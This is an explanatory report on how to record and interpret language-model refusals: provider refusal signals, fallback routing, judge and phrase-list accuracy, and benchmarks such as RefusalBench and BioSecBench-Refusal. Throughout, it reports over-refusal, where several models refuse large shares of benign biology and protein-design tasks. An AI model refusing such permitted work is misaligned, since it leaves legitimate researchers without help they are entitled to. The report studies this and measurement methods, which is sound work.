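For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later turns of the conversation straight to the model that answered, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. Suppose an evaluator asks five questions about a hospital's network and the classifier declines the second. Opus may then answer questions two to five, even if Fable 5 would have accepted the last three. Only the second answer will contain a fallback marker, because no model declined the later questions. Counting markers will therefore miss three of the four answers from Opus, while usage.iterations will show all four.

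The API identifies a conversation by a fingerprint of its opening. Anthropic doesn't specify whether repeated trials of the same single prompt would match, so an evaluator who sends each item ten times should check usage.iterations every time. Sticky routing is not guaranteed, and the API may try the requested model again at any point.

If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 in the middle of a streamed answer, the fallback model, Opus, continues from the text already sent, so the answer comes from two models. Without streaming, the API drops Fable 5's partial answer and Opus writes the whole answer itself.

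### Signals from OpenAI, Google and OpenRouter

OpenAI signals refusals in several ways. Its Chat Completions interface returns the finish reason "content_filter" when a filter has removed content. When developers use Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format, the model's own refusals appear in a separate field, so OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* calls them "programmatically detectable". Blocks related to cybersecurity arrive as an API error with the code "cyber_policy", sometimes in the middle of a stream, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

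That error doesn't always concern the item that produced it. For customers whose data OpenAI retains, it can mean that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access because suspicious traffic passed a threshold, so the 15th item in a test may fail because of the 14 before it. Customers with zero data retention face the same thresholds, but OpenAI may also block their individual requests. Two evaluators could therefore run the same test on the same model and get different errors because their data retention terms differ. An evaluator could send a plainly harmless item after each error. If that item also failed, it would suggest that the whole account has lost access.

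OpenAI may also hold back a streamed answer while it runs an extra check. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if the check fails, the request stops and no tokens appear. An evaluator whose program stops waiting after 30 seconds could record a slow safety check as a timeout.

Google separates blocked prompts from blocked answers more clearly. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that a blocked prompt returns a block reason, while a blocked answer returns a finish reason such as SAFETY or PROHIBITED_CONTENT and the filter deletes the text. An answer that reaches the token limit returns the finish reason MAX_TOKENS. Some blocks have causes other than a judgement about harm. RECITATION comes from a filter that looks for passages copied from sources, and a prompt in an unsupported language may return the reason OTHER. According to a reply on Google's developer forum, *FinishReason*,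 a blocked request returns status code 200, as with Anthropic.

Customers can adjust some of Google's filters. Google lists "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a sample request in the same documentation labels a medium threshold as the default. Evaluators should set the threshold themselves and publish it.

Li and colleagues used the reseller OpenRouter, which translates each provider's finish reasons into a common set based on OpenAI's and keeps the original in a second field (OpenRouter, *Standardized finish reasons*, 2025). If Anthropic returns "refusal", OpenRouter translates it to "content_filter", so an evaluator who wants to know what the provider sent should save both fields.

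When a policy block arrives as an error, OpenRouter gives it the code 403 whether the block came from the model or a filter, and a separate error type identifies which. A 403 can also mean that the evaluator has reached a spending limit, so counting every 403 as a refusal might overstate how often the model refuses. A reply with status 200 can also contain an error, because OpenRouter sends the status before the model produces any output. If a model uses its whole token allowance on reasoning, the reply also has status 200, with no text and the finish reason "length".

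OpenRouter accepts a fallback setting with the same name as Anthropic's, but OpenRouter moves to the next model after any error, including downtime and rate limits. An answer from a second model on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence that the first model refused, whereas on Anthropic's own API it is good evidence.

| Service | Filter blocks the prompt | Model writes a refusal | Filter stops the answer |
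|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "refusal", no text, usually a category | Text, with either "refusal" or an ordinary stop reason | "refusal", sometimes with partial text |
| OpenAI | An error such as "cyber_policy", or no tokens | Text with "stop", or a refusal field under Structured Outputs | "content_filter", or an error during the stream |
| Google | A block reason for the prompt | Text with STOP | SAFETY or a similar code, with the text deleted |
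| OpenRouter | Error 403 with an error type | Text, with "content_filter" if the provider marked a refusal | Error 403, possibly inside a 200 reply, or "content_filter" |

The company hosting a model can also filter prompts and answers. Microsoft does this for the OpenAI models it sells access to, and its service returns an error naming the risk category when it blocks a prompt or answer, according to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*. A GPT model's refusal rate on Microsoft's service may therefore differ from its rate on OpenAI's.

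### How Inspect handles a refusal

Evaluation software can collect these signals into one record. Inspect is a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. It records a Claude classifier refusal as "content_filter" and saves the category. By default, it then passes the item to the scorer like any other output. The item typically gets zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". Zero is the intended score in a response-or-refusal check, but in a test of whether Birch can find a software bug, it makes Birch appear to have looked and failed. The refusal remains in the detailed log, but someone who reads only the average score won't know about it.

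An option called fail_on_refusal makes Inspect raise an error when a model refuses. The error includes the model's name and the refusal category. By default, the first such error ends the run, so an evaluator who wants to count refusals must also set Inspect to continue after errors. The option also applies to any model that grades the answers, unless the evaluator exempts it.

Retries can considerably change the number of refusals recorded. Of Inspect's built-in agents, deepagent retries a refused step three times by default, while react doesn't retry at all. If a model refuses a step 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses the first attempt and all three retries is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. The same model could then have a refusal rate of 40% with react and 2.6% with deepagent. The reduction would be smaller for classifier blocks, since Anthropic warns that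 resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. Evaluators should still publish the number of retries with the refusal rate.

Inspect can also turn on Anthropic's server-side fallback. It then logs the model the evaluator requested, the model that answered and the number of switches for each item, and it includes turns affected by sticky routing. This works only on Anthropic's own API; on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, Inspect ignores the setting and prints a warning.

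### Rules for recording a refusal

An evaluator can decide what counts as a refusal from the metadata, a list of phrases, a judge model or human labels.

The metadata are easy to check and reliable for filter blocks, but they miss most written refusals. If none of the written refusals in the study by Li and colleagues carried a safety code, a rule based on metadata alone would have detected 58 of 2,519 refusals, or 2.3%.

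Phrase matching searches an answer for wording typical of refusals. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I'm unable", "My apologies" and "I don't". If Alder wrote "I don't recommend a pull-through sharpener" in the middle of good advice, phrase matching would flag the answer as a refusal. In that study, people reviewed the responses after the search, which would catch such a mistake.

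*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares phrase matching with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The human labelers identified 94 refusals, a rate of 47%. Phrase matching caught 53 of these, missed 41, and wrongly flagged only four other responses, which gave a refusal rate of 28.5%. Most of the missed refusals used indirect language.

Changes in how models write may be making phrase lists less reliable. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of refusals from early 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic models contained an apology, compared with 0–4% from early 2026 models. About a tenth of all refusals in the main analysis were implicit, meaning they did not directly decline the request. A list built around apologies could make a newer model look more permissive than an older one that refuses just as often.

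A judge model reads the whole answer before assigning a label, so it can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words. The judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* labelled 90.0% of the responses correctly, against 77.5% for the phrase list. It missed seven refusals and wrongly flagged 13 other responses. These errors partly cancel in the overall refusal rate, which the judge put at 50%, only three points above the human figure. They do not cancel when an evaluator compares two models item by item, because each of the 20 errors mislabels an item.

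| Work | Responses checked | Phrase list against humans | Judge against humans | Humans against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200 | 77.5% | 90.0% | κ = 0.81 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) | 450 | 90.0% | 96.3% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | Not tested | 95.0% | 100% |
| *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) | 200 | Not tested | κ = 0.89 and 0.93 | κ = 0.88 |

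The symbol κ stands for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The phrase list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* has an observed agreement of 0.775 with human labels. People labelled 47% of the responses as refusals, and 28.5% were classified as refusals using the list, so the chance agreement is 0.47 × 0.285 + 0.53 × 0.715, or about 0.513. Kappa is then 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

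Phrase matching did much better on the 450 prompts in XSTest, which are safe prompts with alarming wording and their unsafe counterparts. The phrase-matching program that Weidener and colleagues used on biology prompts also did well, although they checked it against judge models, not people. A phrase list's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the prompts and the models, so an evaluator shouldn't reuse an error rate from someone else's test.

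Judges also make systematic mistakes. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a judge's safety labels with people's on 500 responses. The judge marked 43 safe responses as unsafe and three unsafe responses as safe, which raised the measured share of unsafe responses from 37.2% to 45.2%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. A refusal judge with the same weakness would undercount refusals by models that often add such material. In the study by Li and colleagues, 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written refusals included some safer alternative content, compared with 39% across all the models.

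A judge may also be reliable on some labels and less reliable on others. The judge in *Blind Refusal* agreed almost perfectly with two human reviewers on whether a model helped, deflected or refused outright, but kappa fell to between about 0.5 and 0.6 on two subtler labels, engagement and harm. Judges can also refuse to label a response. GPT-5.5, which labelled the responses for Li and colleagues, failed to classify 17 of them because it declined to handle the content. Such gaps probably fall on the most extreme prompts, so leaving them out may bias the result slightly.

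Human labels are the standard for all these comparisons, but human labelers also need clear instructions. In the study by Li and colleagues, two researchers judged whether a model had complied fully, partly or not at all, and they agreed on all 100 responses after refining their definitions over three rounds of practice. Their main rule was to judge what a response does and ignore what it claims to do, because some models announce a refusal and then provide the answer.

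An evaluator whose record has only two values must decide whether to count partial compliance, an answer that delivers a recognisable part of the task, as a response or a refusal. Partial answers made up 3.75% of the responses overall, but 17 of 200 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. That model's rate of written refusals is 67.0% if partial answers count as responses and 75.5% if they count as refusals. For Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning, which gave three partial answers, the same choice changes the rate by 1.5 points.

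An evaluator gets the most complete record by checking the metadata first, giving the remaining text to a judge, and having people label a sample from every model. Technical failures need their own label. The table below shows what each rule would record if used alone, assuming that the phrase list, the judge and the human labellers see only the returned text.

| Event | Metadata only | Refusal phrases | Judge model | Human labels |
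|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier block | Refusal | Response, since there is no phrase to find | Depends on its instructions for empty or broken-off text | Unclear without the metadata |
| Written refusal | Usually a response | Refusal, if the wording is on the list | Refusal in most cases | Refusal |
| Partial compliance | Response | Response, unless a caveat matches the list | Partial compliance, if the scheme has that label | Partial compliance, if the scheme has that label |
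| Fallback answer | Response by stop reason; refusal by the requested model if the rule also reads the model field and usage.iterations | Response | Response | Response |
| Empty output after the token limit | Non-response | Response, since there is no phrase to find | Depends on its instructions for empty text | Unclear without the metadata |
| Timeout | Non-response | Missing, or a response if the program saves a blank answer | Missing, or a guess about a blank answer | Missing, or unclear if the program saves a blank answer |

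## What a response or a refusal shows about a model

Suppose an evaluator correctly records that Birch refused the knife question on March 3. This shows that the evaluator sent the question through one access path that day and got no answer because of a policy decision somewhere along that path. A response from Alder shows about as much, in that some text arrived and met the scoring rule. People who read refusal rates usually want to know something more general, such as whether Birch could have given the advice, is safe, refused because of its training, or is stricter than Alder. Each of these questions needs its own evidence beyond the recorded result.

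### Ability

A refusal doesn't show how capable a model is. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, but Anthropic acknowledges, as Marshall and colleagues note, that without safeguards the model would probably match or exceed its predecessor on capabilities relevant to biological risk. The wording of a refusal doesn't show capability either, because a model can write "I can't do that" about a task it could do.

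To show that a model can't do a task, an evaluator needs graded attempts from a version of the model without the safeguards. Graded attempts at harmless tasks that use the same skill are a weaker substitute. If Birch explains well how to sharpen a chisel on a whetstone, it can probably answer the knife question too.

A response is also weak evidence of ability. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) put medical questions to language models in nine languages and had a judge model score the open-ended answers from 1 to 5. Across ten models, 59.7% of the answers in Zulu scored below 3, compared with 10.3% in English. A check that records only whether a model responded or refused would still count most of those poor answers as responses.

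### Safety

A test can support a claim about safety only if it includes items that a model ought to refuse and someone reads what the model wrote when it didn't refuse. Marshall and colleagues call their refusal rate an upper bound on access to information, since an answer that counts against a model may be wrong or useless. They also didn't test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, so a model with a high score could still answer requests it should refuse under any of these conditions.

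A model can score well on average and still fail consistently on one theme. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the high-risk prompts that the four best models answered but should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

Models may also refuse routine requests more often than hazardous ones. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 routine biology tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data, then tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The researchers think the safeguards were reacting to words such as "pathogen".

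The study's design exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because the researchers kept alarming words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine tasks were full of them. They also counted the roughly 10% of runs that produced nothing usable as not blocked. Even so, the result shows that a model can refuse often and still be poor at detecting concealed hazards.

### Filter or model

Readers often attribute a refusal to a model's training. But a separate filter may have made the decision, and the overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish the two. If b is the share of requests that filters block, and m is the share of the remaining requests that the model refuses in writing, then

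refusal rate = b + (1 − b)m

Very different systems can have the same rate:

| System | b | m | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0 = 40% |
| Model only | 0 | 0.40 | 0 + 1 × 0.40 = 40% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 40% |

If the provider switched off the filter for approved customers, the refusal rate of the second system would stay at 40%. The first system's rate would probably fall a long way, but the evaluator can't tell from the table how far. They have seen the model's behaviour only on requests that passed the filter, and the blocked requests are probably the ones the model would have been most likely to refuse.

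Wintermute and colleagues report real values for GPT-5.5. On the routine tasks, filters blocked 40% of attempts and the model refused a further 4% of all attempts, so m was 0.04 ÷ 0.60, or about 7%. When the researchers instead asked the model to judge whether each task should be accepted, the filters again blocked 40%, but the model rejected 20% of all attempts, so m was about 33%. The model's own refusal rate therefore depended heavily on whether the researchers asked it to do the work or to assess the request.

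A change in b can also look like a change in the model. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER's high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. The API's safeguards accounted for none of the refusals in May and almost all of them in July. Someone who saw only the two rates might have concluded that Google had retrained the model. Separating b from m requires the metadata from each call or, better, access with the filters off. Even then, m doesn't isolate the effect of training, because a hidden system prompt can also make a model refuse.

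### Comparing how strict two models are

If Birch refused more of the 20 items than Alder did, it was stricter on those items under those conditions. Birch is the stricter model overall only if the difference persists when the conditions change, and several studies suggest that it may not.

One condition that affects refusal rates is the date of the test. Marshall and colleagues repeated their May test of four models on July 2, 2026, with the same prompts and grading. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the high-risk prompts both times. Grok 4.20's rate fell from 80.2% to 68.0% and GPT-5.5's from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, moving it from the lowest of these three to the highest. An evaluator who tested Grok in May and GPT-5.5 in July would have found a gap of 28 points between them, although the gap was 13 points in May and 16 in July. On benign prompts,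 no model's rate changed by more than about two points.

The format of the question also affects how often models give a valid answer. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, in five formats. In the format that described degrees of intensity in words, 92.3% of the answers were valid. In the format that required an exchange rate between two outcomes, 71.9% were valid and 8.6% were refusals.

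Nearly all of that effect on refusals comes from Claude Opus 4.8. Hung's totals imply that it refused around 60% or more of the exchange-rate questions and at most about 7% of the others, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid answer every time. The difference between the two models' refusal rates therefore depends almost entirely on the format. Hung concludes that a refusal rate in one format is weak evidence of the rate in another, which seems right for Claude but too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol.

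Hermes, an open-weight model, had the lowest rate of valid answers, at 37.1%, but refused only 1.3% of the questions. Most of its other failures were malformed answers, and it often hit the token limit.

Language had a smaller effect in *HealMed*. Chen and colleagues counted refusals by four commercial models, with 400 open-ended answers per language. They included only explicit refusals that gave no substantive information.

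| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Spanish | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Portuguese, Japanese | 0% | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Chinese | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thai | 0.25% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Swahili | 1.50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 2.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An English-only test would have found no difference between the four models. The differences in other languages are small, since 2% is eight answers out of 400. Chen and colleagues caution that these differences may reflect providers' policies as well as the models.

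The choice of prompts can matter far more than any of this. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts and answered about 98% or more of its benign ones. In the comparison by Weidener and colleagues, it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts. The two tests differ in their prompts, system prompt and settings, and perhaps in the service that ran the model. Neither paper explains the gap. These results don't show whether Kimi K2.6 is strict about biology in general.

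### How RefusalBench works

Weidener and colleagues' RefusalBench has the same name as an earlier, unrelated test by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), which measures whether a model declines to answer when the documents it has retrieved are flawed.

Weidener and colleagues build on earlier work on over-refusal. OR-Bench extended XSTest's idea of using safe prompts with alarming wording to 80,000 prompts and 32 models. It found that models that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. Neither test varies the danger of a request while keeping the task the same.

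RefusalBench tries to do this for computational protein design. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched triples. Within each triple, the task stays the same and the target protein changes. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning research that could help or harm people). Fixed rules assign prompts to these three tiers, based on sources such as the US government's list of select agents, which are organisms and toxins under special controls.

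In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. A panel of three judge models sorted the answers into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. Across all models, the strict refusal rate (direct plus indirect refusals) was 20.0% for benign prompts, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones.

The matching is imperfect, because the dual-use prompt in the published example contains the words "select agent", which a filter could detect without assessing the task. Weidener and colleagues report that no technical keyword appears in only one tier, which is hard to reconcile with this example unless that phrase also appears in other tiers.

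The researchers separately ran 15 plainly harmful prompts as positive controls to check that the test can detect refusals. Each prompt asks for practical help towards a harmful goal and gives no defensive or medical purpose. The researchers expected a refusal rate of at least 95%. Eight models reached that rate: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and all four from Anthropic. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused in only one of 75 trials.

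Positive controls help explain a low refusal rate on the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 7.8% of the main prompts but 96% of the controls, so the test can evidently detect its refusals, and the model apparently treated most of the main prompts as acceptable. Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing in either set, so its answers to the main prompts can't be attributed to careful judgement. However, a model that refuses everything would pass the controls, so an evaluator also needs benign prompts.

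GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of the dual-use research prompts but only 10.7% of the openly harmful controls, which suggests a problem with the controls. The gap may be partly because the researchers used phrase matching to score the controls but not the dual-use prompts. About a third of the model's dual-use refusals were indirect, and phrase matching can easily miss indirect refusals.

### Refusal rate and Youden's J

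Weidener and colleagues argue that refusal rate ranks models badly for safety, and propose a measure from medical testing called Youden's J. In RefusalBench it is

J = refusal rate on dual-use items − refusal rate on benign items

A model that refuses every dual-use item and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. For three of the models,

- Grok 4.20: 81.7% − 3.0% = 78.7 points, or 0.787
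- Claude Opus 4.7: 100% − 76.6% = 23.4 points, or 0.234
- Kimi K2.6: 95.3% − 91.5% = 3.8 points, or 0.038

By refusal rate across all 141 prompts, the order of these three is the reverse.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | All prompts | J | Place by refusal rate | Place by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 | 1st | 13th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 | 2nd | 7th |
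| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 74.6% | 0.677 | 5th | 2nd |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 | 6th | 6th |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 | 7th | 1st |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 0.030 | 14th | 14th |

J also shows what changed between versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts and all of the dual-use ones. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and 21 of them were benign. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, while J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. On this evidence, the higher refusal rate was not an improvement in safety, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of the dual-use prompts.

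But Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite have almost the same J, even though one refuses nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. J also leaves out the borderline prompts and gives a wrongly refused benign item the same weight as a missed dual-use item. A hospital and a biosecurity agency might reasonably disagree with that weighting. Publishing both rates along with J avoids most of these problems.

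The larger problem is that J counts every refusal of a dual-use item as correct, even though these items, unlike the positive controls, have a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, might become an antitoxin. Wintermute and colleagues include a similar request, for peptides that bind a cobra toxin, among their routine tasks because it resembles work on antivenom. Refusing such a request raises a model's J in RefusalBench but counts as hindering legitimate research in BioSecBench-Refusal.

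BioTIER handles this better, because experts decided for each prompt whether a model should refuse it. Whether a model should refuse still depends on who is asking, since Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists have answers to 149 of the 398 high-risk prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents BioTIER results for a model called Beam, and accordingly describes the test as measuring refusal under a specified policy for general users.

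Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to label the borderline and dual-use prompts before anyone could say which refusals were justified. Until then, Grok's first place shows that its refusals match the tier labels most closely. A model that refused only the dangerous dual-use requests might score lower.

The ranking by J also depends on which items are used to calculate it. RefusalBench's online leaderboard uses the positive controls in place of the dual-use items and labels the result the paper's headline metric, although the paper mainly uses the dual-use version. Under the leaderboard's version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.132 to 0.92, which puts it ahead of every Claude model. Both versions are legitimate, but they test different things, because a model may refuse openly harmful requests and still respond in much the same way to requests about a human protein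 and requests about a toxin.

### Partial compliance

Partial compliance made up 15.8% of all results in RefusalBench. The strict refusal rate counts these answers as responses, which has the largest effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dual-use prompts.

| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Non-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 16.2% | 2.1% | 81.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 64.3% | 17.0% | 2.6% |
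| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 42.1% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.1% | 36.2% | 0% | 4.7% |

Grok and Gemini answered about the same share of prompts in full, but Grok's refusal rate was 65 points higher, which makes it look far stricter. If partial answers counted as refusals, the gap would shrink to less than three points, with Grok at 83.8% and Gemini at 81.3%.

Nine of the 18 models in this part of the analysis refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth of them. These nine gave 540 partial answers in total, and the judges cited a safety-related reason for about a third. The other two thirds may have been incomplete for reasons unrelated to safety.

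Whether partial compliance is good or bad depends on what the model left out. As Weidener and colleagues point out, a partial answer might be a complete protocol with a disclaimer, or harmless background. They haven't graded the content, so their data show that partial answers are common, but not how much help those answers gave.

### Sensitivity to the system prompt

Weidener and colleagues repeated part of the test with four other setups, using 36 prompts and five models. The figures below are strict refusal rates.

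| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Nova Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 97.2% | 80.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% |
| None | 94.4% | 80.6% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Model is a senior researcher who uses judgement about risk | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0% | 7.8% | 0% |
| User is a credentialed researcher | 100% | 87.2% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Refuse when in doubt | 100% | 80.6% | 86.7% | 31.1% | 35.6% |

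Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the four alternative system prompts. Under the fourth, which told it to refuse when in doubt, it refused more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer can therefore make this model much stricter with a few sentences, so its refusal rate under the main test's neutral prompt is weak evidence of how it behaves in a carefully configured product.

The researchers interpret the Claude models' stable refusals as a sign of a filter that acts before the model and ignores the system prompt. That is plausible, but the test had limited power to show it. Both Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all five setups, so changes were visible only on 12 benign prompts. On those, Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 41.7% in the main test to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher. This increase is strange,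 and 12 prompts are too few to explain it.

### Weak points in the scoring

The paper defines strict refusal inconsistently, which affects the rates for individual models more than the overall rate. On the dual-use prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate is 31.0% if direct refusals and non-responses count, and 42.1% if direct and indirect refusals count. DeepSeek R1's rate is 4.7% under the first definition and 0% under the second. The supplement gives a third definition, which includes all three categories and would put GPT-5.4 Mini at 45.9%.

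In the system prompt experiment, the conclusion depended on whether refusals were defined to include non-responses. With non-responses included, DeepSeek R1 refused 93.3% of the prompts when it had no system prompt and 77.2% when told to refuse in cases of doubt, suggesting that the instruction made it more permissive. Without them, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%. The conclusion reversed because a judge model had labelled long technical answers as non-responsive. Weidener and colleagues found this error by reading the answers, and they disclose it.

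A smaller flaw concerns disagreements between judges. All three judges chose different labels in 257 of 12,684 results. The paper argues that these cases don't affect the refusal rate, because the final label was a refusal or a non-response in 256 of them. But ties go to the most restrictive label, and only two of the five labels are forms of compliance. Any three different labels must therefore include a refusal or a non-response, which becomes the final label even if the other two judges saw an answer. The flaw affects at most 2% of results, but it makes the judges look more certain than they were.

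The most important weak point concerns Anthropic's four models, which refused 43.8% of benign prompts, 93.1% of borderline ones and all dual-use ones, compared with 12.9%, 16.5% and 25.2% for the other models. After adjusting for task and tier, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. They attribute the difference to the whole access path, not just the models. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 strict refusals (99.8%) carried the reason "safety policy", which they take as a sign of a few standard refusal templates.

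Much of that figure is probably due to a scoring rule. When a result was marked as filtered, the researchers' program recorded it as a direct refusal with the reason "safety policy" without sending it to the judges. The paper doesn't report how many of the 2,223 refusals were recorded this way, but filtered results made up the "overwhelming majority" of Anthropic's refusals in the system prompt experiment and all of them in the positive controls. If the rule had assigned the reason in 2,200 cases, for example, the judges would have chosen it in only 18 of the other 23, or 78%.

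The 99.8% is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic's refusals are worded or what prompted them. The conclusion about the access path may still be right, because the filter markers are direct evidence of blocks. Counting those markers would have supported that conclusion better and also given a value for b.

### The case for a yes-or-no record

Despite these problems, the simple check is worth keeping for finding out which models refuse a lot and which refuse little, because finer labels add almost nothing to that comparison. When Weidener and colleagues counted partial compliance as refusal, the new ranking of models correlated with the original at 0.997, where 1 means an identical order.

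The paper doesn't specify which tiers that figure covers, and the correlation for the dual-use tier alone is lower, at about 0.90 in the published breakdown. Counting partial answers moves DeepSeek R1 from last place to 11th in that tier, because it often gave them but never refused outright. Rates can also change substantially even when the rankings are highly correlated, as with Grok and Gemini. An evaluator who cares about dangerous requests should therefore record partial answers separately, and can still publish the simple rate.

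The simple rate is most useful to people who need to know whether a model will answer. A laboratory that wants to use Claude Opus 4.7 to design proteins has to plan for refusals whether they come from a filter or from training. The most relevant rate is the one for its own kind of task. On benign prompts, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Even at the lower rate, only about a third of automated ten-step runs would finish if each step had an independent chance of refusal. In practice, refusals tend to recur on the same prompts, so some workflows would nearly always finish and others would nearly always stop.

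## How a small set of shared items limits a comparison

In the data from Weidener and colleagues, the Claude models refused some kinds of benign task far more often than other kinds. If an evaluator tested Alder mainly on tasks that models rarely refuse and Birch mainly on tasks they often refuse, Birch could look far stricter even if the two models treated every prompt identically. To rule out differences between prompts, the evaluator needs a shared item set, which contains only items that every compared model was run on.

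Closed models cost more to test, so evaluators are tempted to run them on fewer items than open-weight models. A laboratory can run an open-weight model on all 400 items of a test overnight on its own machines, while a price per call and a rate limit may restrict a closed model to 20 or 50. *APEX-SWE* (2026), a software engineering test, shows how misleading it could be to compare scores from different sets. It has 200 held-out tasks and 50 public ones, with the same scoring and the same balance of two task types. The same models averaged 27.9% on the held-out tasks and 40.7% on the public ones. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on both sets, by 40.5% to 38.7% on the held-out tasks and by 58.7% to 57.3% on the public ones. Someone who compared Opus 4.6 on the held-out tasks with Opus 4.5 on the public ones would conclude that Opus 4.5 was ahead by almost 17 points.

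The remedy is to compare the models only on the items that all of them received, although the small number of shared items limits the comparison's precision. The open model's other results are still useful for estimating its own refusal rate.

Small sets are common outside refusal testing too. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests into a widely used index of model ability. The current version, as described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has these parts:

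| Part | Items | Runs per item | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |

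The six parts with 40 to 132 items carry 70% of the weight.

### The uncertainty in one model's rate

Suppose the evaluator writes a second set of 20 items, and this time Alder answers 18 and Birch 13. A much longer test might give different rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced a standard statistical method to language model testing for estimating how far off the observed rates might be. The method treats the items as a random sample from a large, unseen population of possible items and puts a margin of error around the observed rate. At the time, most publications only printed the highest score in bold.

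The simplest margin comes from the normal distribution. With n items and an observed rate p, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

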